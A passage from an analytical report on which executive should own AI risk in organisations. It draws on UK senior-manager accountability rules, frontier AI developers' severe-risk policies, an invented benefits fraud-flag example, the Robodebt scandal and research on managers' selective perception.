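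A dedicated office of this kind differs from the post of chief AI officer, which BSI says companies typically create to drive strategy and speed up adoption. HSBC and Deloitte's UK firm both appointed their first chief AI officers in 2026.

McKinsey found the most developed practices at organisations that gave ownership to dedicated AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams. These organisations averaged 2.6 on its four-level scale, against 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. A company that takes AI risk seriously is likely both to create such a role and to have better practices, so the role may not have caused the difference.

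The examples of Randstad, Mastercard, IBM and TELUS come from the companies' own accounts to the IAPP and Credo AI. These accounts show how the arrangements are supposed to work, but they contain no case in which an office stopped a product that a powerful executive wanted.

### Risk-led finance and the UK Senior Managers regime

Banks and insurers have long had departments that measure and limit risk, so a chief risk officer (CRO) might seem the natural owner of AI risk there. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also legally requires financial companies to name individuals who answer for what goes wrong. The regime has been in place since 2016 and was a response to failings in the financial crisis, according to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

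Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is mainly concerned with how companies treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, with whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Curvestone, a software supplier, describes four parts:

1. Named people, whom the regulator approves, hold the company's "senior management functions".
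2. Each has a written statement of responsibilities.
3. Each must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area.
4. Conduct rules set standards for individual behaviour.

If a breach occurs, the regulators can take action against the senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This ties accountability to authority more closely than most companies do on their own. A bank can't easily blame an executive for an AI system that the executive's statement of responsibilities didn't cover.

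The regime has no separate function for AI, so companies must decide which existing senior manager answers for it. GLACIS (2026), a compliance guide, suggests that the chief executive answer for strategy, the CRO for managing AI risk, and the heads of business lines for what happens to customers. It also cites a 2024 FCA survey in which 72% of firms said executive leadership was accountable for AI uses, but that category is too broad to show which executive.

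Operations chiefs may be put in charge of AI more often than risk chiefs. According to a briefing by Agentic AI Associates, UK financial technology companies usually give responsibility for AI to the chief operating officer, or to the chief technology officer if they have no COO. This is weak evidence, because the briefing includes no count of appointments, but it fits the regime, whose chief operations function covers a company's internal operations and technology. Risk chiefs may therefore lead on AI in finance less than they appear to, with a technology or operations executive running it and the CRO checking.

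Suppose a lender uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The operations chief keeps the system running, the head of lending answers for its refusals, and the chief risk officer (CRO) oversees the method. If the system wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers, each could blame the others. Agentic AI Associates recommends mentioning AI in the statements of both the business head and the CRO, and recording where one's responsibility ends and the other's begins.

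UK politicians and regulators are debating how much detail to give senior managers about their responsibility for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers about harm from AI. Aveni, which sells AI to financial companies, notes that the FCA's David Geale had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for such harm. The Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance, recommended no new rules. According to Curvestone, none of the firms that took part in the review wanted to change the accountability model.

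Another open question is how well senior managers must understand the tools they are responsible for. The law firm HCR Law asks whether it is enough to know what a tool does in general, without understanding its complex features. Requiring detailed knowledge would favour technologists, while accepting general knowledge would let a head of lending own the loan system with help from specialists. The head of lending is more likely than a technologist to know how a wrong refusal affects a borrower.

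However, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* says ministers and regulators both aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

Personal liability could push attention toward compliance. A senior manager who may have to prove they took reasonable steps has good reason to collect signed reviews, test results and minutes. Some of that work will prevent harm, but some will mainly protect the manager. This incentive, like the one created by fines under the EU AI Act, is the same whatever the manager's profession.

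### Who decides on severe risks at AI developers

Developers of the most advanced models have separate policies for risks of very large-scale harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all published or revised such policies in 2025. The companies often change these policies, so newer versions may assign powers differently.

| Policy | Who decides | Who advises or oversees | Main risks covered |
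|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, and a trust that helps choose its members | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee oversees | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
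| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Internal governance bodies | Internal safety councils | The same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that automates AI research or undermines human control |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who assess the model make a recommendation | The same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |

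Anthropic's policy comes closest to creating a specialist risk owner. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and releasing models, and must tell the board about breaches of the policy that pose a material risk. Under the May 2025 version, the officer seems to own the risks jointly with the chief executive, because the two together make the final decision on whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist and one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post in October 2024. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a founder who trained in physics.

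OpenAI's framework is more explicit about who accepts risk. The chief executive, or a designated person, makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, can only make recommendations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is an entrepreneur and former technology investor. The board's safety committee can delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair in 2024.

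Google DeepMind relies on groups to oversee AI risk. An earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, named the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that might approve a response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a founder and machine learning researcher, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, whose background is in engineering and business, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. An outsider would find it hard to tell which person could block a release.

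Microsoft's best-known figure in AI governance is Natasha Crampton, a lawyer who became its first chief responsible AI officer. Severe risks are only one part of the programme run by the office she led, which also looks after Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, reliability and transparency.

None of these companies gives the final decision on severe risks to a CIO, a CISO or a compliance department, and the risks they list would be unusual in an ordinary company's register. Their policies show that a narrow owner does not always reduce AI risk to security and legal compliance. The cyberattacks the policies cover are ones that someone carries out with the model's help, whereas a corporate CISO mostly worries about attacks on the company.

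The policies still cover a narrow set of risks. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to older patients, or puts thousands of clerks out of work, would not reach any of their thresholds. Specialists in catastrophic risk might therefore overlook everyday harm, just as a security specialist might overlook unfairness. That would support the idea that an owner's expertise shapes what they notice, but count against the claim that attention always narrows toward the same risks.

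The developers' policies are weak evidence even for the general idea. These companies wrote the list of risks into the job before anyone took it, so even a civil rights lawyer who became Responsible Scaling Officer would have to spend much of the day on biological weapons. Several of the companies' founders had worried about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and probably wrote policies and chose colleagues to match. The EU's Code of Practice now also calls for developers to examine a similar list.

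People with similar backgrounds have also disagreed about which risks to track. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked the risk that a model could be highly persuasive. The company dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies employ many machine learning researchers, so professional background alone can't explain why one removed the risk and the other added it.

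Developers have other teams for privacy, child safety, bias and accuracy, so a narrow policy on severe risks does not mean that the whole company ignores other harm. If the focus on catastrophe were crowding out that work, one might expect developers to publish many results on dangerous abilities and few on fairness. Stanford HAI compared the results seven developers had reported for leading models on shared tests of responsible AI, and most of the entries were empty for both security and fairness. It noted that the companies also run internal tests but seldom disclose the results in a comparable form.

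The division matters most to the companies that buy these models. A developer may have carefully tested whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, but never whether it correctly tells an insurer's customers what their policies cover. The insurer has to check that itself, and the person responsible for recognizing the need may be the same person who bought the chatbot.

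## What each profession's methods detect and miss

People who must judge whether a system is safe usually use a method they already know. Security chiefs, lawyers, risk officers and privacy officers each have a standard way to review a system. The argument's second premise is that each method detects some kinds of risk better than others.

The premise that each profession's methods miss some risks largely holds. A competent security team could pass a benefits system that wrongly flags honest people in one group two and a half times as often as those in another, because its methods don't check for that disparity. But the premise supports the claim that the choice of executive narrows which risks get noticed less than one might expect. What lawyers notice depends heavily on what the law requires them to check, and in Australia's Robodebt scandal, government lawyers identified the central problem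 before the scheme began.

### An invented fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system that reads new claims and flags suspicious ones for a fraud officer. The agency withholds payment on flagged claims until the officer has reviewed them. In its first year the system handles 100,000 claims.

| Claims | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
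| Honest, group A | 18,000 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Honest, group B | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4% |
| All | 100,000 | 6,600 | 6.6% |

These figures can make the system look good. It catches four frauds in five. Officers who picked 6,600 claims at random would expect to find 132 frauds, so the system does about 12 times better than chance. It also classifies 94.6% of claims correctly, although a system that flagged no claims would classify 98% correctly.

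But only about 24% of the flags are correct, and the other 5,000 are on honest claimants. Group A makes up 18% of honest claimants but 36% of those wrongly flagged.

Nobody at the agency would come across all of this in their routine work. Officers learn that a flag was wrong only when they finish the review. Estimating the 400 missed frauds requires checking a sample of unflagged claims, and comparing the groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

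### Security teams look for an attacker

Security specialists ask whether someone could misuse the system or its data. They sort the possible damage under three headings: confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system running). A common way to look for weaknesses is threat modelling:

1. Draw the system, including where claims enter, where the model runs and who can log in.
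2. List what an attacker might want to steal or alter.
3. Work out how the attacker could do it at each point.
4. Rank the attacks by ease and damage, and choose controls such as encryption or a second approval.
5. Test the controls and record the weaknesses that remain.

In a US federal agency, the results go to the authorizing official. Success means closing every serious weakness, getting the authorization to operate, and then having no breaches.

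A good team might discover that a contractor can download claimants' bank details, or that a clerk could delete flags for a bribe. It might also worry about the 400 missed frauds, because criminals who learn what the model ignores can write claims it won't flag.

The 5,000 false flags involve no attacker, so the security team would probably pass the system. Security specialists use "integrity" to mean protection against tampering, so a wrong flag meets their standard if nobody has altered it.

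Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft Cyber AI Profile and a planned series of "control overlays", which adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. These should help security teams deal with attacks on models, but they are unlikely to prompt anyone to compare groups A and B.

Some technology executives acknowledge the limits of security reviews. Bill English is both CIO and chief AI officer at the inspector general's office of the General Services Administration, a US agency that handles federal property and purchasing. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* that English said yearly assessments cannot keep up with AI systems that change within weeks, and that agencies cannot leave AI risk to cybersecurity teams alone. English also wanted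 more caution where AI directly affects citizens. This is only one executive, but English holds exactly the posts that the argument about narrowing concerns.

### Risk officers and model validators

A risk officer asks what could stop the organisation from meeting its aims, and whether each risk is within the organisation's risk appetite, the limit its leaders have agreed to bear. The officer enters each risk in a register with an owner's name, scores its likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. Risks that score above the limit need treatment. The officer has succeeded when every risk on the register is within appetite.

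The score can depend on whose loss the officer counts. False flags are almost certain, so their likelihood is 5. If severity means harm to the agency, each one wastes some of a fraud officer's time, which might rate a 2. The score is then 10, and an agency with a limit of 12 would pass the system. If severity means harm to a family without savings when a payment is late, it might rate a 4. The score is then 20, probably near the top of the register. An organisation whose scoring guide measures severity only in money, disruption and bad publicity will tend to get the lower score, whoever fills in the form.

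Banks have a more exacting method, model validation, for the statistical models they use to lend money and detect fraud. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject in April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes three main checks:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the purpose.
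- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what really happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers and conditions change.

The regulators also want "effective challenge" from experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get it changed.

A validator who followed this method would find the 24% figure quickly, because outcomes analysis means comparing the flags with the fraud officers' conclusions. A thorough validator would also sample unflagged claims and discover the missed frauds.

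The gap between the groups is easier to miss, even for someone who looks for unfairness. Suppose the validator checks whether a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and that 576 of the 1,600 frauds caught came from group A. Flags would then be right 24% of the time in both groups (576 of 2,376 in group A and 1,024 of 4,224 in group B). The validator could truthfully report no difference in reliability, even though honest people in group A would be two and a half times as likely to face a fraud review.

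Both results can be true if fraud is more common in group A. If the system catches 80% of fraud in each group, these numbers imply that about 3.8% of group A's claims are fraudulent, compared with 1.6% of group B's. The validator's test measures how likely a flag is to be right, which is what a fraud officer opening a flagged file would want to know. An honest claimant would rather know the chance of being flagged by mistake. Choosing between these tests requires a judgment about fairness that statistical training alone can't settle.

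The new US guidance applies to conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

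The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A benefits agency that borrowed the method and this definition would count missed fraud and wasted staff time as risks. It would count a claimant's hardship only if it eventually cost the agency money.

### What a chief AI officer counts

A chief AI officer usually starts with an inventory. The officer asks each office what AI it uses, records the purpose, supplier and responsible person, sorts the systems by how much they could affect people, and checks that the right safeguards apply. Many officers also track maturity (how well developed the organisation's AI practices are) and adoption (such as how many staff use a tool or how many hours it saves). They judge success by whether the inventory is complete and, if their job is to promote AI, by whether its use is growing.

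The fraud flag looks excellent by those measures. Officers read 6,600 files instead of 100,000 and still catch most of the fraud, though few agencies would have read every file before they had the flag.

The inventory may also reveal something the other reviewers would miss, for example that a second office has begun using the same model to choose people for home visits, a use nobody has tested. But it won't reveal the false flags unless the form includes a field for error rates.

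The chief AI officer may help claimants most by classifying the system correctly. In a US agency, a high-impact label would mean that other people test and assess it, and they may find problems that don't show up in the adoption figures.

### Privacy and civil rights reviewers start with the claimant

Privacy and civil rights officers ask what a system does to the people it judges, and whether the organisation can justify it. Their main tools are the impact assessment and consultation. In a full assessment, the reviewer would:

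1. Describe which personal data the system uses and whether it needs them.
2. Identify who could suffer harm, and how.
3. Compare the results for different groups.
4. Ask those people, or organisations that represent them, what the system would mean for them.
5. Recommend changes, and repeat the assessment when the system changes.

The reviewer has succeeded if the remaining harm is justified and people can contest a decision.

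A civil rights specialist would compare error rates and find the 10% and 4% figures. Consultation could then help explain the difference. Perhaps many people in group A have casual jobs, and the model has learned to treat a sudden change in income as a sign of hidden earnings. A claimants' organisation might point this out at the first meeting and could also describe what happens to a family when a payment stops.

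Privacy and civil rights officers can also work against each other. Privacy specialists try to collect as little sensitive information as possible. Suppose groups A and B differ in ethnicity, which the agency doesn't record. A privacy officer may count the missing record as a success, but a civil rights officer can't compare the groups without it. A privacy officer working alone might well restrict the contractor's access to bank details and then approve the system.

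Neither specialist is likely to look for the 400 missed frauds, because their method starts with the people the system could hurt, and undetected fraudsters do not complain.

### Wide and narrow compliance

A lawyer reviewing the fraud flag would establish the facts, identify the legal duties that apply, and check whether the agency meets them. If it might not, the lawyer would estimate the likelihood and cost of losing a case, recommend changes, and make sure the agency keeps records it could defend to a judge or an auditor. The lawyer has succeeded if the agency can use the system lawfully and prove that its use is lawful.

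What the lawyer notices depends on the duties. Imagine three versions of the law:

- The agency must tell claimants that it uses automation, and must keep a log of every flag. The lawyer checks the notice and the log, and passes the system.
- The agency must also avoid putting a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. The lawyer now needs error rates for each group and will probably ask a statistician for them. The gap between 10% and 4% becomes the main finding if the law protects group A. If group A is simply people with casual jobs, it may not matter legally.
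- The agency may hold back a payment only if it has evidence that the claimant is not entitled to it. A flag that is right 24% of the time is poor evidence. The lawyer would object to stopping payments before the review, whichever group the claimant belongs to.

How much compliance covers depends on the country and the use. The first law only requires the lawyer to check paperwork, while the other two require the lawyer to examine what happens to claimants. The claim that technology executives reduce AI risk to "security and legal compliance" treats compliance as a small category, which is true only under some laws. Even an owner who cared only about compliance would have to consider effects on rights wherever the law requires an impact assessment, as US and EU rules do for some systems.

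Even under a broad law, estimating liability can make a serious harm look small. If ten of the 5,000 wrongly flagged claimants sued and won $2,000 each, the agency would pay $20,000, and the estimate would leave out the harm to the other 4,990. A cautious lawyer might also advise against comparing the groups, because a claimant's lawyer could later demand the results.

| Fact about the invented system | Who would normally find it |
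|---|---|
| A contractor can download bank details | Security team, privacy officer |
| 400 frauds get through | Model validator, perhaps the security team |
| Only 24% of flags are right | Model validator; a lawyer if the law requires evidence |
| Honest people in group A face 2.5 times the risk of a flag | Civil rights officer; a lawyer if the law protects group A; a model validator who picks the right test |
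| Payments stop before anyone has shown fraud | Claimants' organisations; a lawyer if the law requires evidence |
| A second office uses the model for home visits | Chief AI officer |

### Robodebt: who saw which warnings

Real reviewers don't work separately on a tidy set of numbers. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, shows what happened when several kinds of specialist did find problems. It was simple automation rather than AI. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains the calculation:

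1. Take a person's yearly earnings from tax office records.
2. Spread them evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, invite the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the $13,000 in earnings comes to $500 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

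Rules about AI could easily exclude a system like Robodebt. The US bank regulators, for example, exclude simple arithmetic and most rule-based software from their definition of a model. An organisation that reviewed only its AI might therefore not have reviewed Robodebt.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, developed the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced what people in each department knew. The table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) and Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023).

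| When | Who saw the problem | What they saw | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DSS lawyers | Debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law | DSS did not promptly share the advice with DHS | Attorney-General's Department |
| 2014 | DHS staff | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | DHS kept developing the proposal | Attorney-General's Department |
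| 2014 | An assistant director in DHS's compliance branch | Nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts | Her director shared the doubts but felt pressed for time | Macdonald |
| January 2015 | DSS policy officials | The proposal needed a change in the law | DHS took the references to averaging out of its brief | Attorney-General's Department |
| 2015 | DHS staff running a pilot | About 60% of people did not respond | A draft brief to the head of DHS went no further | Attorney-General's Department |
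| 2016–2017 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer | Staff lacked the information to calculate debts properly | She told her managers and later the head of DHS, but the scheme continued | Attorney-General's Department |
| January 2017 | DHS lawyers | They could find only weak legal arguments for averaging | The chief counsel did not recommend independent advice | Attorney-General's Department |
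| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal | Averaged tax data could not prove a debt | DHS did not appeal, and kept averaging in other cases | Attorney-General's Department |

The warnings mostly fit the second premise. Lawyers saw the conflict with the law. DHS staff who compared averaged debts with manual ones did something close to a model validator's outcomes analysis. Taylor worked on individual cases and saw that the files lacked necessary information. According to The Canberra Times, she warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in mid-2017. Welfare organisations objected to making claimants prove that they owed nothing, but the government had not consulted them before the launch.

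People outside the relevant profession also made predictable mistakes. The scheme began in DHS's Customer Compliance Branch, where "compliance" meant checking whether claimants had followed the rules. The officials who proposed it were not lawyers. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier, relying on a provision that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015, but SBS reports that it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

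Blind spots explain only part of the failure, because the decisive legal and accuracy problems had come to light before the scheme started. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* notes that there is no evidence the 2014 legal advice reached DHS at the time. But DSS officials told DHS its substance in January 2015, months before the scheme began. In the bank regulators' terms, DSS had the knowledge and independence for effective challenge, but did not exert enough influence to get the proposal changed.

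The case also fits poorly with the claim that an owner from technology narrows risk to security and compliance. The general manager responsible for the proposal ran a division that policed benefit payments and was under strong pressure to find savings. An official who cared only about legal compliance and took the DSS advice seriously would have stopped the scheme.

Legal training was not enough protection either. Two DSS lawyers worked on the 2014 advice. In 2017, when the national ombudsman was investigating the scheme and the department needed a different answer, one of them wrote new advice that supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. This is fairly strong evidence that instructions and incentives can outweigh professional training.

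Some officials also hid what they knew, and no method of assessing risk works well if officials conceal its results. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, the general manager by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015 and a DSS deputy secretary by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including the DHS chief counsel.

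The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it recovered, so even a register limited to financial risks should have listed a serious one. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being affected by the scheme.

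The Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations mostly add checks and do not hand responsibility to a different kind of executive. They include consulting welfare organisations and frontline staff before changes, attaching legal advice to budget proposals, and having a public body audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. Together, these methods would have given Robodebt's critics more chances to be heard.

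One scandal cannot show how often specialists catch problems in time. Hindsight can also make warnings look clearer to investigators than they were at the time. Still, a written finding that 95% of the results differed from manual calculations took little hindsight to understand.

### Do shared frameworks remove the blind spots?

Competent professionals draw on more than the habits of their own field. A security chief, a lawyer and a risk officer can all use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which covers security along with qualities such as fairness, privacy, safety and reliability. Its four parts are govern (set responsibilities and culture), map (understand the use and its context), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). If everyone follows the framework, the owner's profession should matter less.

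This is a good reply to the crudest version of the argument, which assumes the CISO has never heard of bias. A CISO who applied the framework to the fraud flag would at least have to ask whether the flag treated groups fairly. Ideally, the CISO would then realise that the security team can't answer the question and call in someone who can.

However, the framework leaves users a lot of freedom. An OECD database entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Two careful people could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the fraud flag, one by checking whether flags were right equally often in both groups and the other by comparing how often honest people in each group were flagged. Security teams will also have the Cyber AI Profile and control overlays, which are closer to their usual work, so a busy team might reasonably start with those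 and do little else.

The shared list of risks can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST says it is revising the framework. The new version may still cover harmful bias, but a security chief who relied on the framework to make up for gaps in their own training could not count on its contents staying the same.

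Robodebt gives another reason for doubt. In 2004, more than ten years before the scheme, an advisory body called the Administrative Review Council gave Australian officials a shared set of principles for automated decisions, which were to be consistent with lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. A lawyer, an IT manager or a compliance officer could have understood them. The principles did not lead DHS to seek a clear answer on whether averaging was lawful, and the ombudsman was still reminding it of them in 2017.

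Shared frameworks probably help most when they lead a reviewer to consult another specialist while the system is still easy to change, and much less when one team fills in every section by itself.

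## Whether professional background changes what managers notice

The argument's third premise is that people notice what their profession has taught them to notice, so most security chiefs whose usual checklist would miss the unfair fraud flags won't look beyond it. Management researchers have studied a version of this idea, called *selective perception*, since the 1950s.

Research gives only limited support to the idea that professional background changes what managers notice. One famous early experiment supports it, but later studies found that a manager's past career has less influence than that experiment suggested. The question managers are asked, their current task and their colleagues all seem to affect what they notice, perhaps more than their training does. Research on privacy work is consistent with this, because privacy specialists took a broad view of their job in some companies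 and a narrow one in others.

### Twenty-three executives and a steel company

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published an early experiment in 1958 as *Selective Perception: A Note on the Departmental Identifications of Executives*. They gave 23 middle managers from one large manufacturer a long, factual description of a steel company. Before discussing it, each manager wrote down the problem they thought a new company president should deal with first.

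*I’ll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in a popular guide to decision-making, gives the best-known result: 83% of the sales executives named sales, but only 29% of the others did. Those percentages stand for five people out of six and five out of 17. Dearborn and Simon's full counts were:

| Executive's department | Number of executives | Named sales | Named unclear organisation | Named human relations |
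|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The three executives who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. Dearborn and Simon had asked all the executives to think about the whole company, and nobody's budget depended on the answer. They concluded that the executives had absorbed their departments' outlook so thoroughly that they applied it even when they had no reason to.

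The sample is very small. Ten of the 23 executives named sales, including five of the six who worked in sales. If department made no difference, at least five of the ten would be sales executives about 3% of the time. If one of those five had written something else, the figure would be about 13%.

Three of the four accountants named sales, which one would not expect from their training. Dearborn and Simon explained that these accountants were analysing the profitability of products at the time and often dealt with sales staff. They offered this explanation after seeing the answers, so it only hints that current work may matter more than professional training.

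The experiment also measured what executives prioritized rather than what they noticed. A sales executive could have spotted every problem in the case and still believed sales should come first. Similarly, an owner of AI risk who puts security at the top of a long and varied list has still noticed the other risks on it.

### Later studies found a weaker effect

Researchers usually explain results like these with mental models. *How influential is experience*, a study of large diversified companies, describes the theory that executives carry models of their business that determine which experiences they notice, how they interpret them and which decisions seem right. A career in sales would presumably build a model centred on customers.

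In *Selectivity and selective perception*, Walsh (1988) recorded managers' entire work histories, not only their current departments, and separately measured their belief structures, the sets of ideas they used to make sense of a business. The managers then worked on an ill-structured problem, one with no obvious definition or solution, and Walsh used three measures to score how they handled the information. The managers "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors", contrary to the usual view since Dearborn and Simon.

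Walsh had changed several parts of the original experiment at once, which made it hard to tell why his results differed. Beyer and colleagues (1997) systematically replicated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* and concluded that the results differed because the procedures did. Dearborn and Simon had asked managers for only one problem, and managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more.

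A chief executive can probably get a CISO to mention a wider range of risks by changing the question, which is much easier than putting a different executive in charge of AI risk. Asked for "our biggest AI risk", the CISO will probably mention a data leak. Asked for every way the new claims tool could go wrong, the same CISO may well mention wrong decisions, angry customers and staff who trust the tool too much.

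Beyer and colleagues also found that belief structures did not explain the link between experience and perception, contrary to Walsh's theory. The relationships they did find between managers' areas of experience and their perceptions were mostly negative. They suggested that experience may lead managers to overlook some things, which they called "selective imperception", as well as to pick others out. An AI risk register could therefore be narrow even with an ordinary number of security entries. The sign would be a missing kind of risk, rather than a surplus of risks from the owner's speciality.

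Replications based on written cases are limited because the case writer had already collected the relevant facts, and the managers only had to pick them out. The owner of the fraud flag would first have to get someone to calculate error rates for each group. Encouraging a CISO to think of more problems may lead to that request, but the CISO still can't see the error rates until someone calculates them.

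Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in their own organisations. Work experience in a particular function had no effect on which changes the executives perceived outside their organisations, but it had some bearing on the changes they perceived in their organisations' effectiveness.

A plausible reason is that most executives will hear about outside events, such as a new AI law or a lawsuit over a competitor's hiring tool, whatever their training. To judge whether their own organisation is doing well, they have to decide what counts as doing well, which leaves more room for professional habits. That would be a problem for managing AI risk, because many of the harms are failures of the organisation's own systems. But a field study can't control what each executive had the chance to see, so this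 explanation is tentative.

Executives also learn from one another. In *Determinants of executive beliefs*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and colleagues (1999) compared how well senior executives' beliefs were explained by their experience in particular functions and by the influence of fellow executives. Social influence was the better explanation. They argued that executives reproduce beliefs by interacting with each other.

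If that is right, a CISO who spends every week with the heads of claims, privacy and customer service may come to see AI much as they do, and a civil rights lawyer placed in an IT department may start to think like the engineers. But the evidence for this is indirect. Executives who work together may share beliefs because they face the same facts, or because the same chief executive chose them for their similar views. The study also examined beliefs, and a person can believe something matters without noticing every instance of it.

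Managers in different functions can notice the same things but differ in what they care about. In *Managerial Values Across Functions*, Posner, Randolph and Schmidt (1987) surveyed managers in personnel, marketing, finance and manufacturing. They found several significant differences in values that could cause trouble between departments, along with many similarities. A finance manager and a personnel manager might both notice that an AI tool makes clerks' work more monotonous but disagree about whether to list that on a risk register.

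The later work therefore supports a narrower claim than Dearborn and Simon's. People's department probably affects their choice when they have to pick the single most important problem, but the effect weakens when they have time and encouragement to look for more. This still matters for busy executives, who often report only their top few risks, though the organisation has considerable control over the outcome.

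### How a task hides what lies outside it

A person's current task can limit what they notice, whatever their profession. *Executives' Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) distinguishes noticing (treating something as a signal rather than noise) from sensemaking (working out what the signal means). A CISO who never sees the error rates for groups A and B has failed to notice the gap. A CISO who sees the 10% and 4% and assumes that people in group A are less honest has noticed the gap but misinterpreted it. More data would help the first CISO, but the second needs someone to challenge that assumption.

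Starbuck and Milliken regard filtering as a necessity rather than a fault. A person who gave equal attention to every sound couldn't use a telephone on a noisy street, and no organisation can monitor everything. When executives assign staff to watch certain markets and prices, they implicitly treat other things as background. Staff then tend not to report what falls outside their assignment.

One of their examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. That morning, inspectors sent to check for ice noticed that the booster rockets, where the fatal fault turned out to be, were extremely cold. They did not report this crucial fact because it had nothing to do with their assignment. An engineer asked only to check an AI tool for security weaknesses might likewise notice that it gives wrong answers and leave that out of the report.

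Organisations can also ask the wrong people. When managers at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, wanted to know how serious a threat electronic calculators were, they had their salesmen interview Facit's customers, who almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators. But the number of customers was plummeting, and the interviews missed those who had already switched to electronic machines. An AI owner who surveys the staff who use a claims tool could make the same mistake, because the survey would miss claimants who gave up after a wrongful delay.

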